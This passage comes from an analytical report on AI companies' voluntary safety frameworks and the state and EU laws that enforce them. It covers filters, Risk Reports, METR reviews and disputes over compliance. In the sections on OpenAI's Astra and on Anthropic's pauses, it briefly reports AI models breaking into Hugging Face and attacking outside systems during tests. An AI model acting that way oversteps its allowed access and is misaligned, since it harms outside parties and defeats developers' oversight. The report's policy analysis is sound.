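| Staff | Object in meetings, report a breach, resign or talk to the press |
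| Directors | Ask for reasons, refuse approval or replace the managers |
| Customers | Ask for assurances or buy from another company |
| Reporters | Print the rule beside the decision |
| Legislators | Question the company or write a stricter law |

If the managers expect enough trouble, they may install the filter before anyone complains. This restraint is hard to observe because the bad decision never happens.

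The managers may change the rule instead. If Alder has promised to publish changes and its reasons for them, the same people can compare the old and new versions and judge the explanation. Alder can still go ahead, but it can't credibly claim that the rule was always so lenient.

*Full Disclosure* (2007), a study by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil of laws that make organisations disclose information, argues that disclosure works when it becomes part of people's ordinary decisions. People have to notice the information, understand it and act on it, and the organisation has to notice their reaction and respond. Hygiene grades in the windows of Los Angeles restaurants work well because a diner sees the grade at the door, knows what a B means and can eat somewhere else.

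For a safety framework to work the same way, someone has to notice a departure from it, understand what the departure means, and be able to penalize the company. All three are harder than with restaurants. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report devotes more than 60 pages to misalignment alone. Few customers will read the whole report, and fewer could tell whether a change to a filter matters. Customers also have less reason to act than a diner who protects himself by avoiding a dirty kitchen, because leaving an AI company over its biological filters means losing a useful product and makes them hardly any safer.

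A change is even harder to notice when no published rule covers it. OpenAI's framework no longer promised a Preparedness team, so the company did not have to announce the disputed July 2026 change in that team, and the public learned of it from the press. According to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle biological and cyber risks separately.

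Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment in February 2026, by contrast, was easy to notice and understand. thezvi observes that almost all mainstream coverage described it as abandoning or walking back the company's core safety promises. It is less clear how much the removal hurt Anthropic. The company kept the new version, and the harm thezvi describes is mostly a loss of trust, which may matter only when Anthropic next asks people to rely on its word.

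### The safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic's filters against biological and chemical weapons are probably the best example of a published rule changing what a company did. Anthropic says it developed increasingly accurate classifiers, which screen users' questions and the model's answers, to comply with its ASL-3 standard. It activated the safeguards in May 2025.

The order of events supports this account. The policy had called for stricter safeguards since 2023. In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding plan for them with four layers: access controls suited to different users, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring to catch what the classifiers missed, and a rapid response to newly discovered ways around the safeguards. Seven months later, Anthropic put the stricter safeguards into effect, although it was not certain that its new model required them.

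Without the policy, Anthropic would probably still have built some filters. Some of its employees worried about biological weapons, and a model that helped with an attack would have ruined its reputation. Other companies built similar classifiers, which Anthropic counts as a sign of its policy's influence. That may be right, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted comparable frameworks after Anthropic did, but the companies may also have been responding to the same dangers and fear of blame.

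Almost all the evidence about Anthropic's motives comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its policy worked. But Anthropic also said in the same announcement that the policy had largely failed to create agreement about AI risks, so the announcement was not purely promotional.

A rule can also work without publication, and engineers might have built the same filters to satisfy an internal document. Publication added a penalty for giving up, because Anthropic would have had to break a known promise or amend it in public. Anthropic still narrowed the security half of the same standard shortly before the release. It says it could meet ASL-3 on its own and "at reasonable costs", but it dropped the commitment before reaching the harder levels. A published rule therefore seems to have been most useful where the company needed a push to do something feasible.

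### OpenAI's conduct over Astra

Constantin reports that OpenAI paused work on Astra in August 2026 when it concluded that the model might be critical for cybersecurity. It also stopped about two weeks of reinforcement learning aimed at deployment and put its largest frontier training run on hold. In September, OpenAI confirmed the rating and began to release Astra, but Axios reports that it limited the model's most powerful cyber tools to a small group of testers.

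OpenAI's framework required safeguards during the development of a critical model, and it appears to have worked as intended. But the company would have been under heavy pressure even without a published framework, because its models had broken into Hugging Face only weeks earlier.

The scope of the measures helps to separate the effect of the break-in from that of the framework. OpenAI's new monitoring extended to models that nobody had rated critical. The framework did not require this, so the break-in explains it better. The limits on Astra's cyber tools, however, applied only to the model and the kind of risk that had been rated critical.

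By then, Anthropic's own policy contained no general commitment to pause. But after its models also attacked outside systems during tests, the company paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It later resumed most of them and kept some paused until staff could review them. Since two companies with very different rules did much the same thing after similar incidents, OpenAI would probably have paused some of its training even without the framework.

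Without published levels, OpenAI might not have told the public so plainly how dangerous Astra was. It could have called the model "highly capable" and restricted a few features. But it had to decide whether Astra met a definition anyone could read, and once it said yes, an ordinary release would have been very hard to defend.

The framework had already failed in another way, because a published threshold cannot restrain a company that does not realise how close its model is to crossing it. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

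### What the Risk Reports revealed

Anthropic has published two Risk Reports under its new policy, in February and on August 14, 2026. The second came out within the promised six months. It described the company's models as of July 15, exactly 30 days before publication, which is the longest gap the policy allows.

In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment from "very low" to "low" and disclosed an unreleased internal model, Model 2, that it had no plans to sell. Anthropic also disclosed that contractor chats had run without bioweapon filters for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

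Outsiders could hardly have discovered this lapse themselves, so the duty to publish was useful here, but it evidently did not prevent the lapse. Whether Anthropic broke its promise to maintain the filters depends partly on whether the contractors counted as trusted users, whom the policy allows it to exempt.

The Next Web considers the missing filters the most serious matter in the document, but notes that most coverage led with the misalignment rating. That rating was easy to report because it had risen one step on a simple scale. The missing filters were disclosed in a later section on chemical and biological weapons. A company can disclose something fully and still avoid many of the consequences if readers don't find it or don't see why it matters.

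### Redactions and outside reviews

Readers also see only part of what Anthropic writes. Anthropic removed a whole appendix from the February report. The policy now requires it to disclose each redaction and try to give a brief reason, but acceptable reasons include protecting trade secrets as well as public safety.

Outside reviewers can read material that the public cannot. METR published four reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments in 2026, though the policy did not yet require any. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and in May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of the February Risk Report on automated research. In the autumn, it reviewed two sections of the August report, one of them in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

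| Review | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over the text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| March: sabotage | The unredacted report and other materials | Not compared here | METR expected Anthropic to change the public version |
| May: automated research | Five passages missing from the public version, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions | Not compared here | METR again expected changes to the public version |
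| October: misalignment | The internal report only | Could veto the review or redact any part, but did neither | METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments and kept its conclusions |
| November: automated research | A private version and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information, and did | METR agreed that the risk was low but thought a threshold had plausibly been crossed |

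The first two reviews suggest that an outside reviewer can improve a report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also marks where its conclusions rest on evidence the public cannot see, so readers know when they are relying on METR's word.

The veto in October is harder to defend, even though Anthropic did not use it. When the policy requires a full outside review, Anthropic promises to let reviewers publish anything except confidential information. The October review was voluntary, so the veto broke no promise, but a reviewer who knows that a company can suppress the result may soften it. Jurkovic and colleagues expected different terms in future, because Anthropic had since announced deeper access for independent evaluators.

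The terms were better in November. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether important findings depended on it. It had also seen far more. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says that METR spent 11 weeks examining internal test scores and training data and interviewing staff. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

METR found that scores on Anthropic's own capabilities index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure. Rodriguez reports that METR admitted readers would have to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal.

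The review still made an important disagreement public. Anthropic had concluded in August that its models had not reached the threshold for automated research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who said after reading her colleagues' findings that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared "already" crossed. Five days after METR published the findings, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold.

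METR's review may have prompted that decision, or Anthropic may have reached it independently, based on what it expected of its next models. Anthropic made the disclosure in the filing for its share offering, so its duties to investors may have mattered more than its safety policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could also have asked for an outside review of the August report, but had not done so when thezvi discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

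### How Anthropic graded its own goals

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is easier to follow because most of its goals have a date. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the original wording of goals the company has completed, changed or dropped.

| Goal | First target date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Begin one to three ambitious security projects | April 1, 2026 | Two projects under way by April 2 |
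| Study how rules on keeping customers' data affect safety | April 1, 2026 | Finished on March 29, with no new goal afterwards |
| Publish proposals for regulating AI | July 1, 2026 | Met by July 8, according to Anthropic |
| Plan a research environment under extreme security | May 15, 2026 | Moved to September 30, then "broadly achieved" |
| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | September 30, 2026 | Met |
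| Check Claude's training and behaviour against its constitution | October 1, 2026 | Partly met, then retired |
| Find weaknesses in filters better than the bug bounty does | January 1, 2027 | Met on October 6, 2026 |

This is a good record overall, and Anthropic supplied some useful evidence. In the comparison with the bug bounty, its automated system attacked three generations of filters with eight questions each. It beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 cases and matched it in the other, taking one or two days instead of weeks or months. Because Anthropic published these details instead of announcing only that it had succeeded, outsiders can question the result. For instance, the test used only filters against biological weapons, while the goal had also included chemical weapons.

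The retired goal is more revealing. Anthropic had planned to check a representative sample of its training data against Claude's constitution, the document that describes how the model should behave. It stopped doing this routinely because the checks found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. Dropping the routine checks may be a sensible way to save staff time, although a check for rare problems can be worth keeping even if it usually finds none. Anthropic also admitted that it had tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than it intended. It now promises at least to keep the public constitution up to date.

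Anthropic described this goal as "retired" rather than missed. Readers can dispute that description because the archive shows the date, the original plan and the shortfall. But nobody outside the company could require it to keep the goal.

In the Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) expected to complete most of its goals before AI could automate or dramatically accelerate top-level research, which it thought plausible as early as the beginning of 2027. It declared that threshold met in November 2026, but two of the measures it had listed, central records of all critical AI development and automated investigation of attacks, were not due until January 1. The declaration concerned expected models, so Anthropic might still finish in time, and anyone can now ask whether it has.

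### What the annual review will check

Anthropic plans a yearly outside review that will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer might check whether Anthropic published its Risk Reports on time, briefed the trust, recorded changes to the policy and investigated complaints from staff.

Under this wording, the reviewer would not have to decide whether the risk was low. In the case of the contractor chats, the reviewer could pass Anthropic for properly reporting the missing filters without considering how much danger their absence had created. The policy also contains no promise to publish the review, so the public might not learn of a failure.

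There is a reasonable case for such a narrow review. An auditor can check dates and records without being an expert on biological weapons, and routine checks can uncover carelessness that might cause worse failures. Other reviewers can judge the science. But the policy requires that scientific review only in limited circumstances, so in other years outsiders might check the procedures but not the conclusions.

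### Objections to relying on publication

The most common objection is that the companies grade themselves. thezvi complains that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides what a good argument is. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rated six ways of governing AI against principles from political theory, and the companies' voluntary commitments did worst. Rost found that they met none of his three conditions for accountability, which are that outsiders can see what a company does, that the company must justify itself to a competent body, and that this body can impose consequences.

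METR's reviews partly answer the first point, since METR saw internal evidence and publicly disagreed with Anthropic. Rost's claim that companies' self-reports are the only form of accountability is therefore too strong. But METR could not penalise Anthropic or make it justify itself, so the other two points stand. Rost also acknowledges that the ratings are one person's judgement.

Karnofsky complained that under the old RSP, burdensome consequences discouraged a company from declaring that it had crossed a threshold. The same objection applies to relying on publication. Anthropic's declaration in November seems to support him, because under the new policy it did not automatically lead to a pause. But if METR is right that the models had plausibly crossed the threshold by July, lighter consequences did not produce a prompt declaration. OpenAI declared Astra critical despite the burdensome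 consequences, perhaps because a denial would have been hard to believe after the break-in. Letting an outside body decide whether a threshold has been crossed would address the problem more directly than lightening the consequences.

A company can also disclose a risk instead of restraining itself. Anthropic, for example, must report a high risk but does not have to stop. Managers may even feel freer to take a risk once they have described it honestly. The best counterargument is that a frank report gives staff and officials the evidence they need to demand restraint. Anthropic delayed its next model weeks after disclosing that it had met the threshold, which is consistent with this argument but does not prove it. Disclosure will face a harder test if a company reports a high risk when a rival is about to overtake it.

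Finally, most people whom an AI disaster would harm cannot contest the company's decision. Anthropic's employees have some means of doing so, since at least 200 of them must receive the unredacted Risk Reports, and staff can report violations anonymously, including to an executive who does not answer to the officer in charge of the policy. The public has no such channel, and even elected representatives may have little more success. In a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress criticised Anthropic's "unwillingness" to give them information they had requested about its models' cybersecurity incidents.

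The same letter contains some evidence in favor of publication. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. By then, Anthropic's earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months. OpenAI's disclosure may have prompted the review, but it gave the people at risk no power over what either company did next.

Rost describes an arrangement in American medical regulation that could be adapted to give outsiders more control. Makers of AI medical devices can agree with the Food and Drug Administration in advance on which changes they may make, and changes beyond those limits require a new review. An AI company could likewise agree with a public body on which revisions to its framework it may make freely. For example, it could replace an outdated test without delay but would need permission to remove a filter.

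## Do earlier pledges limit what companies can do later?

Earlier pledges have made it hard for a large AI company to operate without a safety framework, but they do little to stop the company from weakening its framework. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. None of the three states specifies which safeguards a framework must contain.

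### What path dependence means

In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, the political scientist Paul Pierson (2000) argued that early choices can be hard to reverse because each step in one direction makes staying on course more rewarding compared with switching. This makes another step in the same direction more likely.

A standard illustration is an urn with one red ball and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the chance that the next is red rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and after two reds it is 3/4. Luck in the first few draws can largely decide the mix of colours after a thousand draws.

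Pierson borrowed four causes of this effect from the economist Brian Arthur: high set-up costs, skill gained through practice, the advantage of doing what others do, and the expectation that others will continue. All four apply to safety frameworks to some extent. A company pays to build its tests, and its staff get better at running them. Outsiders find similar frameworks easier to compare, and companies may adopt practices early because they expect the law to require them.

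Pierson argued that after an early choice, change continues within narrower limits until something overwhelms the forces behind that choice. The choice may also have been a poor one, since an option can get ahead early without being the best.

A pledge can limit a company's later choices if rivals copy it, if the company hires staff and sets up routines around it, or if legislators turn it into a legal duty.

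### Copying between companies

Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's. Copying has also become easier, because METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) offers sample wording that anyone may use freely, with blanks for a company to fill in. The draft is based mainly on the European Union's code of practice, so a company that starts from the draft will probably end up with a framework that suits regulators.

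Weak terms can spread in the same way. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each added or broadened a competitor clause between October 2024 and April 2025. The timing is consistent with copying, but the companies faced the same competition and may have had the same idea independently. OpenAI, at least, did not copy the wording, since it attached conditions that the other two lacked.

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found weaker promises to pause. This doesn't clearly confirm GovAI's warning that other companies might treat Anthropic's revision as an excuse, because OpenAI rewrote its framework ten months before Anthropic dropped its commitment.

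Google DeepMind released a new version of its framework two months after Anthropic's, and Meta had a fuller framework by July, so either could have followed Anthropic's example. The warning is therefore plausible, but it remains unproven because the timing alone is weak evidence. Evidence that a company had adopted Anthropic's new wording or cited Anthropic's decision as a reason would be much stronger.

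### Staff and routines

If set-up costs matter, a company should tend to keep the safeguards it has built and drop those it has only promised. Anthropic's 2026 revision fits this prediction, since the company kept its existing safeguards and weakened only its promises about later ones. However, the safeguards it kept were also the affordable ones, so Anthropic might have made the same choice for that reason alone.

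OpenAI's experience is less encouraging. It kept its advisory group when it rewrote its framework in 2025, but the framework no longer mentions the Preparedness team, which OpenAI may since have disbanded. Routines may slow a change more than they prevent it. Karnofsky succeeded in getting Anthropic's policy revised, though it took him a year.

### How voluntary frameworks became law

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, explicitly links the pledges to the law. In their findings, the legislators noted that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all developers reported consistently or sufficiently, and concluded that reporting had to be mandatory. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, repeats the finding almost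 word for word.

The companies had thus given legislators a ready-made duty to impose, and could hardly call it unworkable when they were already fulfilling it. States then copied one another. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, Governor Gavin Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the Illinois act as substantially modelled on the laws of California and New York.

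The table compares the three state laws with the safety and security chapter of the European code.

| Law or code | Does it fix a safeguard? | What must a company do when it weakens its framework? | Who enforces it, and with what maximum penalty? | From when? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days | Attorney General; $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
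| New York, RAISE Act | No | The same | Attorney General; $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No | The same, with a yearly outside audit | Attorney General; $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | January 1, 2027, but January 1, 2028 for the framework and audits |
| European Union, Code of Practice | Partly, for security | Record the change and its reasons, and send the new version to the EU's AI Office | European Commission; 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties under the AI Act from August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 |

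### What California requires

SB 53's main duties apply to a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and whose group had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Such a developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten matters, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using models internally.

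The company still decides what its framework contains. For example, it must describe its approach to using outside assessors, but it could arguably do so by explaining that it uses none, as under paragraph VIII of the Seoul Commitments. Once the company puts a safeguard in its framework, however, it must by law maintain that safeguard for as long as the framework requires it, so a legal duty to follow a procedure can create temporary substantive duties.

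Under SB 53, a company that makes a "material modification" to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and justify it. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define the term, so a company could argue that a small change in wording did not count. The 30-day period also seems to let a company change its framework before announcing it. Suppose Alder, the imaginary company from earlier, adopts its weaker version internally on Monday, switches off its filter the same day, and publishes the new version on Friday. It would probably comply with the law. Anthropic's promise to publish changes before they take effect is stricter.

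California's law is firmer about reports on new models. A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and outsiders' role in them by the time it deploys a new frontier model. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. In the example of Alder's late safety report, the deadline would be February 1, when 50 selected customers got access, unless they were mainly testing the model. Calling the release "experimental" or a "preview" would not change the deadline.

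The law also protects employees who work on catastrophic risks and report a danger or a violation to the Attorney General. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties, and without such reports the office would know little about what happens inside a company.

The penalties are small. The maximum, $1 million, is at most 0.2% of revenue for any company the law treats as large. Lawmakers had reduced it from $10 million, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. An earlier draft, which a California State Assembly committee analysed, would also have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not require them.

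### What New York and Illinois added

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill in June 2025. That initial version forbade a large developer to deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a substantive duty that a company could not satisfy by publishing a plan. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December but objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

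New York Governor Kathy Hochul agreed with the legislature to change the RAISE Act. The replacement, which she signed on March 27, 2026, repealed the original text and followed California's model. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law also omitted outside audits and lowered the fines. New York's law therefore became weaker partly because California's came first, the kind of result Pierson warned about.

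New York improved on California's law in some respects. A company must describe "in detail" how it handles each of the ten matters, and report a critical safety incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules, including new reporting and publication requirements, without another statute, so it can tighten the procedures as it learns which ones companies are exploiting.

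The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state Senate, restores the audits by requiring a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, apart from payment for the audit, and that payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents and must report any material departure from the law's requirements, including the duty to follow the framework. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

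These terms are much firmer than those of the White House accord, which also promises an auditor but does not require the results to be made public. The auditor still checks only whether the company has followed the law and its own framework. If Alder replaced its 95% filter standard with "acceptable" filters, the auditor would apply the new standard. But an audit should at least reveal whether Alder switched off a filter that its framework still required.

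### The European code

The European Union comes closest to deciding what a framework must achieve. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Williams and Freund explain that the Code's safety and security chapter spells out the relevant provisions of the Act.

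Under that chapter, signatories must consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A signatory therefore could not drop manipulation from its European framework the way OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework in 2025. Each company still sets the level of risk it considers acceptable, but it must justify that level and may not go ahead if the risk exceeds it.

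The chapter is more specific about security. It lists measures such as encrypting unreleased model weights, and a company that omits one must use another that achieves the same objective. This commitment is substantive but allows new methods, much like the wording suggested earlier for replacing outdated safeguards.

A company that changes its framework must record what it changed and why, and give the full version to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, within five business days. The framework must also remain state of the art, so the regulator has grounds to object to a weaker version even if the company has explained it properly. In the American states, by contrast, a company that weakens its framework has to do little more than explain the change honestly.

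A company may decline to sign the code, as Meta did, or withdraw from it. It must then show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

### Could the federal government override the state laws?

Congress could override SB 53, which expressly yields to federal law where the two conflict. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order requiring the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the task force would have to persuade a judge to block it.

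Congress had still not passed federal legislation in September 2026. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act in July, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass something similar, according to Capitol News Illinois. For now, the rules come from the states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three state laws a "de facto national compliance standard" because developers operate in those states as well as in the rest of the country.

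Companies that already follow the state rules have less reason to fight them. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald. Anthropic (2025) had endorsed SB 53, although it preferred federal regulation to a patchwork of state laws. In a later policy proposal, Anthropic argued that Congress should override state law only with a rigorous federal system at least as strong as the measures it proposed. Company support may help these laws survive, but it probably also reflects how little they require beyond what the companies already do.

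SB 53 also lets companies meet its incident reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule. Illinois lets companies comply with its whole act in a similar way, but under the Senate's text the federal rule would also have to require independent audits. A federal reporting rule without audits would therefore not release companies from the Illinois audits unless Congress overrode state law.

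### The allegation against OpenAI

The first public test of SB 53 came within weeks. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as its first with "High" cyber capability. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had graded companies on their Seoul promises, alleged that OpenAI had not applied the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required at that level. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) covers the dispute.

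OpenAI replied that these safeguards were needed only if a model combined high cyber capability with "long-range autonomy", meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the model's safety report. It judged from indirect tests and expert opinion that the model lacked such autonomy, but admitted it had no definitive way to measure this.

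The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the point, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already ranked first in tests of autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find the framework ambiguous.

Much depends on whether OpenAI interpreted its framework or changed it. If the framework already contained the condition about autonomy, OpenAI only had to judge reasonably that the model did not meet it. If the safety report added the condition, OpenAI had arguably made a material modification, and should have published a revised framework with a justification. Otherwise, a company could use each model's report to rewrite any rule that model would break.

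OpenAI's good faith might not be a complete defence. SB 53 excuses inaccurate statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. Good faith could still affect the size of the penalty, which depends on how severe the violation is.

The dispute had no public outcome when Nolan reported it on February 10. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. SB 53 does not require the office to explain a decision not to sue, so outsiders may never learn whether it accepted OpenAI's reading or had other priorities. A published decision would have helped companies with ambiguous frameworks.

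Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said the alleged breach was especially embarrassing because the law demanded so little. A company may choose its own plan and change it as needed, but it must be honest about the plan and follow it.

### When is a broken pledge deceptive?

American consumer law may cover pledges that the frontier AI laws do not. Under a 1983 policy statement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law nationally, considers a claim deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. A claim is material if it is likely to affect which products people buy or how they use them. The FTC presumes that express claims and many safety claims are material.

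The clearest case would be a false statement about the present. If Alder advertises that its model has a working biological filter when the filter is off, it misleads customers even if its framework allows it to turn the filter off. A promise about the future is harder to challenge, because Alder might have meant to keep the filter and later changed its mind for good reasons. A regulator would have a stronger case if Alder never intended to keep its promise, or continued to advertise it after abandoning it.

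A revision clause helps the company, but may not always protect it. Gateway Learning, an American seller of reading courses, promised not to share its customers' personal information, then changed its privacy policy and rented out information it had already collected. In 2004, the FTC charged that applying the new policy to the old information was an unfair practice. The company settled, so no court decided the point. An AI company might face a similar charge if it used a safety promise to sell year-long contracts, then quietly weakened the promise for those same customers.

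The analogy is limited because Gateway Learning's customers had handed over their own information, whereas a biological filter mainly protects people who have never bought anything from the AI company. A business that chose a supplier for its promised security would have a stronger complaint than a person who used a chatbot to write emails. SB 53 avoids this difficulty because it bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk whether or not they affect a purchase.

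The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order, often lasting 20 years, and seek fines if the company violates that order. An order requiring a company to keep a safety promise would bind the company far more tightly than the original pledge.

States have their own consumer laws. In June 2026, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, accusing them of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings while marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). According to the complaint, the state is suing partly under its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and wants to hold Altman personally liable.

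These are only allegations, and they concern the dangers of a consumer product more than a breach of the Preparedness Framework. But the case shows that a state can challenge a company's safety claims without an AI-specific law. It could also make other companies more careful about what they claim.

### Does legal force lead companies to promise less?

A law that makes companies follow their own frameworks gives them a reason to write undemanding ones. Suppose a company called Alder promises a filter that stops 95% of test attacks, but the filter stops only 93%. A rival promises "appropriate filters", and its filter stops 60%. Under SB 53, Alder has broken its framework and may face a penalty, while the rival has probably complied, despite its weaker filter, because its promise was less specific.

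A company can reduce that danger by keeping its legal framework separate from its voluntary one. Anthropic did so in December 2025, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out such a plan. In its announcement, Anthropic said the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary safety policy and might go beyond the law or differ from it.

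Anthropic also said that the new law, SB 53, would stop companies from "quietly" abandoning their transparency practices as competition intensified. Two months later, Anthropic openly removed its commitment to pause from its voluntary policy. Because that policy was not its designated legal framework, Anthropic could argue that SB 53's rules on amendments did not apply.

SB 53 probably did not cause Anthropic to drop the commitment, despite the suspicious timing. Karnofsky had begun arguing for the change seven months before California enacted the law, and the company's stated reasons were mainly about competition. Still, the decision may have been easier because Anthropic did not have to remove the commitment from the document that the Attorney General can enforce.

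Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear threats as well as chemical and biological ones, while version 3.0 of its voluntary policy dropped radiological and nuclear weapons and its references to cyber operations. This also counts against the idea that companies simply make their legal promises narrower than their voluntary ones. SB 53 includes all of these dangers in its definition of catastrophic risk, so the law may have kept some of them in Anthropic's public commitments after the company removed them from its voluntary policy.

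The separation could also encourage companies to set more ambitious goals. If a company could be fined for missing any published target, it would probably publish fewer targets, and Anthropic's Roadmap, with its dated goals, might not exist. This is a good reason to keep aspirations out of a binding framework, but a much weaker reason to keep out a safeguard that the company says it already has in place and intends to maintain.

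The voluntary policy is still partly subject to the law, even though it is separate from the legal framework. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear. If Anthropic claimed in its voluntary policy to maintain filters that it had knowingly switched off, it could violate that ban. The Attorney General might also argue that the policy is itself a "frontier AI framework". The law defines one as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and the policy fits that description well. Anthropic could reply that a company identifies its legal framework when it publishes one for that purpose, and the law's text does not settle the question.

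OpenAI made a similar separation with its Frontier Governance Framework, three months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. There is no evidence that the dispute prompted the change. But anyone who now accuses OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by departing from its Preparedness Framework may first have to show that the Preparedness Framework is legally binding.
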